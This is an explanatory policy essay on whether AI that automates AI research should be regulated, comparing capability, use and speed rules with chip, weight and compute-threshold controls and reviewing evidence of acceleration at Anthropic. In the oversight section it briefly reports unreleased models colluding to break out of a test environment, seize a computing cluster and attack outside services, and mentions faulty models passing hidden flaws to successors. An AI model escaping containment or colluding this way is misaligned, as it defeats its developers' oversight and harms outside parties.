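# Should AI That Automates AI Research Be the Controlled Item in AI Governance?

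## What would it mean to control AI that does AI research?

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems for research and development work that human AI researchers and engineers would otherwise do, such as writing training code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. The companies that build the most capable models already use them this way, and hand over more of the work with each new model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop where AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts discussed the practice, gives two reasons for concern. As AI systems do more of the research, people may understand and control less of it. And if the research speeds up, companies, governments and the public will have less time to notice a dangerous new capability and respond to it.

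Some people in the industry now want the law to limit AI that does AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed speed limits on AI-driven AI development among five principles for new legislation. Such limits would be unusual among AI rules. Governments that regulate frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, have mostly based their rules on things that an official can count or a company can lock up.

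### What officials can count

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. They are physical goods, so a customs officer can inspect a shipment and a government can refuse an export licence.

Training is a long process in which a program feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the errors shrink. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the files, and their models are called open-weight models. Others guard the files because a thief who copied them would have the whole product.

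Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it before training starts, and lawmakers can use it as a rough stand-in for how capable the model will be.

Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before public release and sometimes without one. Most AI R&D automation happens this way, and it involves no sale or export for an official to see. According to Toner and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies often start working with a new model before its release, and the European Union's AI Act may not reach internal deployment outside the EU.

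### The research loop

AI research works in a loop. Someone chooses a question, for instance whether more worked solutions in the training data would make a model better at physics. Someone writes the code for an experiment, runs it on a small model and reads the result. Then someone decides whether to drop the idea, try a variant or build it into the next large training run. That run produces a new model, and the loop starts again.

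The research group Epoch AI, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), divides AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of a task that a person still drives and reviews. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but the scale shows that "automated" has no single meaning. A company at level 2 and a company at level 5 could both truthfully report that AI does their experiments.

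Agents can most readily take over the middle of the loop. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it edit files, run programs and work towards a goal for hours. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. Agents also start experiments, watch them and repair them when they crash. Their skill varies between tasks in ways that would be hard to guess. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves a model to users.

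AI's ability to interpret results is more mixed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems already draw charts and find patterns across many runs. But Anthropic says people are still better at judging whether to believe those patterns, as well as at choosing problems and recognising dead ends.

People have mostly kept the first and last steps of research, choosing the question and deciding what to do with the answer. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sorted the output of the company's agents by Epoch AI's six phases, and high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

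It is unclear how long that will last. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a bad decision, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests the models can catch some bad decisions, which is much less than running a research programme requires.

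A law based on a list of human tasks may also become outdated. Epoch AI warns that future AI systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like present research, and that some tasks may disappear. For example, agents that share information in other ways do not need a memo summarising the findings. Chan and colleagues expect human effort to shift towards other tasks, such as verifying that agents designed and ran their experiments correctly.

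### From data filters to a self-built successor

When each new AI model helps build the next, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement (RSI).

The idea of AI that does AI research is much older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965), a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in *Good 1964*, a blog post by flyingpenguin). Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (extracts on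 organism.earth).

Good's argument starts with a machine that is already better than everyone at everything, but AI companies have started with much less capable models. Before training a model, engineers have to remove the bad material from a collection of data too large for a person to read, so they have an existing model grade the material and keep what scores well. Toner and colleagues describe this use of one model as a judge as routine and massive in scale. The old model helps shape the new one, so AI is already improving AI in a limited sense, but few people would find this alarming.

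Further along, agents write most of the training code. One employee of a frontier company told the same workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. Further still, agents run whole projects. In April 2026 Anthropic described a safety project in which agents designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The far end is full RSI, in which a model designs and trains its successor with no human involvement. Nobody has reported reaching it, and OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get there safely.

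Anyone drafting a law on "RSI" has to decide where on this range the term begins. Anthropic reserves it for the far end, where a system can develop its own successor fully autonomously. A ban using that definition would forbid nothing that companies are known to do today, but one using a broad definition would outlaw even the data filter. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also questions the word "self". In the cases so far, a company uses one model to help make another, and much of the improvement comes from the company's staff, chips and money.

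### Three ways to write the rule

A controlled item is whatever triggers a duty under a rule. To create one, lawmakers have to name a thing, set a threshold and attach a duty. This is fairly easy with training compute. The thing is a training run, the threshold might be 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and the duty might be to notify a regulator, get a licence, submit to a review or stop altogether.

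AI R&D automation has no such obvious unit. Chan and colleagues propose tracking it with several metrics, including how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its research spending between labour and capital. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the difficulty of deciding what value of a metric indicates too much risk. Before lawmakers can set that threshold, they have to choose whether the law should name what a model can do, what people do with it, or how fast AI is improving.

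A capability rule applies to a model because of its abilities, whether or not anyone uses them. Toner and colleagues note that several AI companies already have this kind of rule in their safety frameworks. Under these rules, a company must strengthen its safety and security measures when a model reaches a set level of skill at AI research.

A use rule applies to an activity. Amodei's "speed limit" is a use rule, despite its name. Under its central provision, as summarised in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström,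 2026), the company will not use the model during the wait for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". That wording does not stop Anthropic from selling the model or using it for other work, such as accounting.

A speed rule applies when AI progress becomes too fast, whatever the cause. The thinking behind it appears in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an earlier essay in which Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. To turn that into law, a regulator would need a measure of pace. One candidate comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as they would have risen in two at the earlier rate. METR attributed 80% of that acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty".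 Salvaggio, who reports the estimate, adds that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. A regulator with no better access than the public would struggle to enforce a speed rule.

### One coding model, two uses

Suppose a company trains a new coding model and sells access to a hospital, whose software team uses it to repair the program that schedules operations. The company's own researchers use the same model to design their next training run. The model proposes a mix of data, writes the code, tries several versions on small models and recommends one. Both teams use the same weights, and much of the work is also the same. In each case, the model reads a large body of code, changes it and tests the changes.

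Suppose first that lawmakers require a licence for any model that can complete half of a standard set of AI research tasks without help. The coding model passes the test, so the rule covers it wherever it is used, and the hospital has to wait for a licence that has nothing to do with scheduling operations. If the law only required the company to guard the weights more closely, the hospital would hardly notice. The main advantage of a capability rule is that the company can run the test before anyone uses the model.

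Now suppose that lawmakers instead forbid companies to use a new frontier model to make future models more capable until an outside review is complete. The hospital can carry on as before, but the company's researchers have to stop or go back to an older model. This rule fits the worry about AI research most closely, but its boundaries are unclear. If the hospital's team asks the model to help train a small program that flags abnormal X-rays, a carelessly worded rule would cover that too, because it is also AI development. Inside the company, the rule could instead miss work it was meant to cover. Toner and colleagues define AI R&D as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, while Chan and colleagues include safety and security research. A researcher who has the model look for faults in the training code could honestly call that either capabilities work or safety work.

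Researchers can go back to an older model when a newer one is restricted. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research with its Astra model to high-security environments because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved much of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A rule that restricts one model may therefore affect which model researchers use more than how much research they do.

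Finally, suppose a company must suspend large training runs if its models improve more in one year than they used to in two. Neither the hospital's use nor the researchers' use would trigger a suspension. The company could let the model design the entire training run, provided progress stayed under the limit. It would also break the limit if it progressed too fast by adding chips and human researchers, with no help from AI. Switching to an older model would not exempt the company, because the rule depends on results. The drawback is that the results are known only after the faster progress has happened.

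| Rule | What triggers it | The hospital's scheduling repair | The maker's training-run design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rule | The model passes a test of AI research skill | Covered | Covered |
| Use rule | Someone uses the model to make future models more capable | Not covered | Covered |
| Speed rule | The maker's models improve faster than a set pace | Not covered | Covered only if progress exceeds the limit |

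Lawmakers can also combine the forms. Anthropic's 14-day wait is limited by capability, because it applies only to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and by use, because it restricts only one kind of work with that model. Under a similar law, the hospital could start on its scheduling program the day the model went on sale, but the maker's researchers would have to wait.

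## What do controls on chips, weights and training compute miss?

The United States restricts exports of AI chips, and in January 2025 it issued a rule to restrict exports of model weights too. The European Union, California and New York place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. None of these controls depends on whether a model does AI research. They affect research automation indirectly, since agents need chips to run and their models must first be trained.

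### Chips and chip-making machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the US Commerce Department, has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment since October 2022. It rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations the chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

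Until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse a licence to send such a chip to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and under a limit on memory speed, including the H200. The exporter has to show that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the chip's US sales, and an independent US laboratory has to test samples. The bureau still presumes it will refuse licences for faster chips.

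A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s. Running nonstop at top speed, those chips would take just over two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies well below the scale of frontier training. The rule exempts recommender systems, such as those of online shops, so whether a chip needs a licence can depend on what the customer does with it, as under a use rule.

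Governments can also restrict the machines that make the chips. With few suppliers, such a control is easy to run, but only while the suppliers' governments agree to it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and the Netherlands does not let it sell them to China. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reports that the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further by targeting an older generation of machines and support for equipment already in China. It would give allies 150 days to align their own controls. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that five EU countries backed the Dutch government's objections to the bill at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November.

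### The withdrawn control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, contained the first US export control on model weights. According to *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a developer would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. Officials would have presumed approval for exports to 18 allies and partners and denial for exports to all other countries.

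Open-weight models were exempt because US export rules do not cover published technology. The threshold would also have risen with the best open-weight model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer would not have needed a licence to export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded the rule. Morrison Foerster lists the entry for model weights among the parts removed. That leaves the United States with no export control written specifically for weights.

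### Training compute as a legal trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the same class. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff needs some way to decide which models to examine.

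California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses 10²⁶. The figure appeared earlier in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, and in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research finding ties 10²⁶ to catastrophic risk. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

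### Why regulators count compute

A developer can estimate training compute with a short formula before the model exists:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token and about four more when the training program corrects the prediction. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

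The estimate also gives a rough forecast of a model's ability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as compute and data increase. Caputo argues that this predictability let regulators prepare for a model knowing only its inputs. Regulators could also track who was building one, since only a few companies could gather the chips and electricity. Those companies could afford the paperwork, and the rules didn't apply to ordinary users.

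The reasoning for controlling weights was simpler. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to control where copies of the weights went, citing a US intelligence assessment that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks.

### The same ability for less compute

A compute threshold is a proxy for ability, but the compute needed to match a given model keeps falling as researchers find better model designs, data and training methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Amodei guessed in a January 2025 essay that the efficiency gain had reached about fourfold a year, which means a halving about every six months.

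If the halving time is h months, a model that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs 10²⁶ ÷ 2^(t/h) after t months.

| Halving time | After one year | After two years | After three years | Falls below 10²⁵ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 27 months |
| 6 months | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
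| 5 months | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²³ | 17 months |

A developer who repeats the work a year later needs less training compute than the California and New York threshold in every row. On the eight-month estimate, the compute needed for the same ability drops below the EU threshold early in the third year. These estimates are based on how well models predict text, and skill at AI research may follow a different trend.

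The leading companies will probably stay above the thresholds anyway, because they use their efficiency gains to train stronger models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but warn that, as chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models, so regulators spend their time on the wrong ones. SB 1047's drafters tried to prevent this by adding a second condition, that training must have cost at least $100 million. A regulator could also revise the threshold regularly, but would need to know how fast the compute needed for a given capability was changing.

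AI R&D automation could speed up the decline in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If agents cut the halving time from eight months to four, the compute needed would fall as far in one year as it now falls in two. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case that a compute threshold handles badly. A company uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design and stays below the threshold. Lawmakers could treat the second model as covered because a covered model helped to invent it. They would then have to decide how much help counts, and whether a third model that the second helped to invent is covered too.

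### Ability added after training

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It did better when it had more time, and therefore more computing power, for each question. OpenAI also released a smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

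Later work has made small models stronger still. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only four billion parameters. Researchers had it write many attempts at a problem and repeatedly merge them into better ones, and it performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Software around a model can also make it more capable. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. Once someone has worked out how to build a system like that, others can copy it cheaply.

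A regulator who looks only at training compute can't tell whether a company later runs one copy of the model for an hour or ten thousand copies for a month. This is a large omission for automated research, because a company can get more research out of the same model by running more agents, letting them think longer and giving them better tools.

Lawmakers can count more than the initial training run when they measure a model's compute. A recital to the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by a model), which covers part of the compute used to build a reasoning model. It leaves out the compute used when people run the finished model. Caputo suggests counting that too, with cloud companies reporting unusually heavy use to the government. He concedes that this would be more intrusive than monitoring large training runs, because someone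 would have to find out what customers were doing. It might also fail if dangerous work needed no more compute than ordinary work.

Goemans and colleagues still want to keep rules on models and add others. A strong base model often gains more from good tools than a weak one does, so training still limits much of what comes later.

### Copying a model through its answers

In a method called distillation, a developer sends a large set of questions to one model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, on the replies, including the worked steps if they are visible. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model, using about 800,000 examples to train smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. One of the students outperformed o1-mini on several tests.

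Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, without moving the teacher's weights. Stealing the weights requires breaking into a guarded system, but distilling the model may require only a paid account. A weights control like the 2025 one would not have stopped this, because it applied to the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and training a student can take far fewer. The seller can limit the number of questions, hide the worked steps or close suspicious accounts, but these measures all concern access to the model's answers, which export officials do not see.

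Distillation has limits. The student model must already be reasonably capable, and it usually learns the teacher's strengths only in the areas that the questions cover. Copying skill at AI research would require many examples of research work, including long sessions in which an agent runs experiments and reacts to the results. These are harder to collect than answers to mathematics problems.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this gap by also covering models distilled from a covered model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The rule applies when abilities are passed from one model to another, but to enforce it, a regulator would have to know where the distilled model's training data came from.

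### Work that never leaves the company

Suppose a Californian company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then runs ten thousand copies of it for six months to design its successor. The chips are already in the country, the weights stay on the company's servers, and the model's training compute does not change while the copies work. A regulator who monitored only chip exports, weight releases and training runs would see nothing new until the next large run began.

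The 2025 control on weights would not have restricted this work even if the government had enforced it. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, but ArentFox Schiff notes that the rule required no licence for permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a listed ally. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but the duty depends on a training-compute threshold, so it could miss a company whose agents ran on a smaller model.

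Some risks inside a company do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a foreign government stealing a powerful training method from a developer that guarded it carelessly, then building strong models of its own, all without taking any chips or weights. If agents start producing such methods in large numbers, companies will have more of them to protect.

### Rules for the company

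Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger for regulation on the company. In their sample wording, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare this with banking, where a safe product can become risky overnight because of something the firm does. A covered company might have to report regularly on new abilities in any model it was training, storing or using. Officials would not have to decide when an updated model counted as new, and the rule would cover internal use from the start.

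Ball and Ramakrishnan regard underinclusiveness as the more worrying objection. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the largest spenders will miss many of the people who have those abilities. They admit they have no very good answer for those models, although they think the largest developers would still need their own rules. Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. This worries them less, because courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and there are few frontier developers to watch.

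The proposal settles which companies have duties, but lawmakers who wanted those companies to slow or pause automated research would still have to define automated research. California has already moved partway toward the proposal by combining a compute threshold with a revenue test.

### Where chips and weights still work better

Caputo makes the broadest case against relying on scale. Writing in early 2025, he argued that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, might be running short of useful text. If so, progress would depend more on new ideas, and more companies could reach the frontier. Rules that assume a few firms with enormous training runs would become less effective, and export controls on chips might become useless.

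Caputo's own paper contains the main objection to his argument. The methods that were replacing pretraining also use a great deal of compute, both to generate synthetic data and to let models reason for longer. Automated research may need a lot of compute too. Caputo suggests that companies could eventually turn compute into innovation fairly predictably, in which case the number of chips would limit how many agents a company could run and how many experiments they could try. His forecast that many developers would reach the frontier has also not clearly come true. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues still described frontier development as the work of a small number of companies.

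Chip controls also work on companies that do not cooperate. A government can block chip sales to a company that would never let an inspector in, without deciding whether that company's agents are doing capabilities research or safety research. The government can act years before a dangerous model exists. Enforcing a limit on research automation requires someone to see what happens inside the company, which usually takes the company's consent or a court that can compel access.

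Weights also need guarding, because a legal waiting period binds the company that trained the model but wouldn't stop a thief from using a stolen copy for AI research the same day. Security has to be in place before a theft, since nobody can recall a copied file.

Chips are also harder to replace than a particular model. When OpenAI restricted research with its Astra model, its researchers could switch to other models because they still had the chips.

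## How strong is the case for controlling AI research automation?

Supporters of a separate rule on AI R&D automation argue that this automation could bring many dangerous abilities sooner, that people could lose track of the work, and that companies do most of it before anyone outside the company has seen the model. The seriousness of the first problem depends on whether AI is speeding up AI progress, which researchers have only begun to measure.

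### From one ability to many

AI companies usually test for one danger at a time, such as whether a model can help someone make a virus or break into a computer network, and add safeguards if it can. Skill at AI research could increase several dangers at once, because the research produces another model, which may be better at biology, hacking and much else. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities, 18 of whom worried that self-improving AI would amplify other risks.

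Faster AI research could leave too little time to build defences against dangerous abilities. Suppose such an ability is three years away and the defence against it takes two years to build, which leaves a year to spare. If AI research then goes twice as fast, the ability arrives after 18 months, and a defence that still takes two years comes six months late. AI might speed up the defence too, but perhaps by less, since a vaccine still needs clinical trials and a factory. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives biology as an area where defenders might fall behind. AI models can already design working viral genomes, and they outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures.

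Automating AI research could weaken oversight even if it didn't speed up progress. Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. A company could clear the backlog by reviewing less, or by having another copy of the model review the code. A model with a hidden fault might then pass it on to its successor. Companies already struggle to control new models. In July 2026, according to IFP, copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

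Companies may also keep more of their best models to themselves. Only four of the 20 researchers who gave Field a prediction expected companies to publicly release a model that could do AI research. A company might gain more from using such a model for research than from selling it, and customers could use its answers to train a competing model. A rule that applies only when a company sells a model would not cover models used only internally. IFP adds that a widening gap between internal and public models could give one company a lot of economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion.

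A broad limit on the research would also delay benefits that faster AI progress could bring, such as new medicines and better safety methods.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technical and policy tools needed to "deliberately pace" such research. More than 1,300 people had signed by August. According to Field, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic, and OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

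The letter's signatories wanted governments to be able to slow automated research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They specified no threshold or measure. They also gave no detailed evidence, so in August IFP published a report that divided the letter into three claims and tested each one.

IFP found some support for the first claim, that companies are close to fully automating AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation by 2028, and METR projected in a simple forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Models have improved quickly at software engineering, but the evidence on "research taste", the ability to pick experiments worth running, is less clear.

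The second claim is that automation would pose serious risks. IFP considered the risks plausible but hard to evaluate, because the case for them is mostly reasoning about what faster progress would do. IFP also allowed for a much milder outcome, where full automation only keeps progress going at its current rate. This could happen if improvements became harder to find, or if skills learned on problems with checkable answers did not carry over to messier work.

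The third claim is that governments should build the option to pace. IFP answered that "pacing" could mean many policies, some of them bad. It favoured setting thresholds for the riskiest research activities and moving resources to other work once a company crossed one. It also argued for preparing early, because if something went badly wrong and officials had no plan, the public might demand a cruder response, such as a ban on new data centres. IFP therefore looked for measures that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks turned out to be small. Many of its 23 recommendations would help the government measure and understand automated research, while others concern areas such as export controls and electricity supply.

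The signatories know the work first-hand, but they also have reasons to believe in it. Field's interviewees gave several explanations for why company researchers expect self-improving AI sooner than academics do: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join AI companies, they see progress there that outsiders don't, and their employers need to impress investors. Of the 25 interviewees, 20 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but 16 at some point expressed doubt that the improvements would compound.

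### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from a low single-digit percentage to more than 80% in about 15 months. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because a line count doesn't measure the code's value.

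A second figure is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads, which the company puts at 26% in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Todd's projection extends a short trend a long way. A company can hand over its easiest projects first, and the rest may take much longer.

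Neither figure shows how much faster the research goes. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much AI increased their output. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the figure, taken literally, would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including time in meetings. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

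People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 experiment, METR let experienced programmers use AI on some tasks and not on others. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved much since then, but self-reports still vary. In a later survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

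Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out the research gain from the code count. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with code, and that coding and other work combine in a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

researcher output = (code output)^0.5 × (other output)^0.5

If code output rises eightfold and other output stays the same, researcher output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so Kwa borrows another formula, from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of AI progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Multiplying labour by 2.8 then makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

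So eight times the code might mean less than twice the progress. The gain could be even smaller if AI writes longer code for the same job, or if researchers are building tools they wouldn't have bothered with before. It could be larger if AI also helps with reading, planning and writing. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with these assumptions.

### Has progress sped up?

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers.

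METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

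By contrast, IFP reported that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It fitted several curves to past scores and checked how well each one predicted scores left out of the fit. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, and a new kind of model can speed up progress whether or not AI did any of the research behind it.

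Epoch AI tracks models from many developers, mostly after release, while METR looked only at Anthropic and could include its unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that this difference changes the result. The public models alone could support a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change in the trend. The newer internal models make that harder to believe, and adding recent ones raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

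When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The 1.4 figure is more recent than the August data and suggests some acceleration across the industry, but much less than at Anthropic.

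The cause is harder to establish than the speedup. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives several possible explanations for the jump in early 2026. Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period, or it might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. Models might have picked up general skills that helped on every agent benchmark. AI might also have made the researchers much more productive, though Todd doubted this at the time.

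METR's later work makes it more likely that AI is contributing to the acceleration in AI progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current speedup to AI, but other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need compute to test ideas, separate from the compute used in the final training run. If AI helps them produce more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more chips to test them. Under the Greenblatt formula that Kwa also uses, doubling research labour speeds up software progress by about 46%, and doubling experiment compute as well brings the increase to 100%. By this calculation, AI's work alone explains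 less than half of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that this strengthens the case for rules that restrict research compute.

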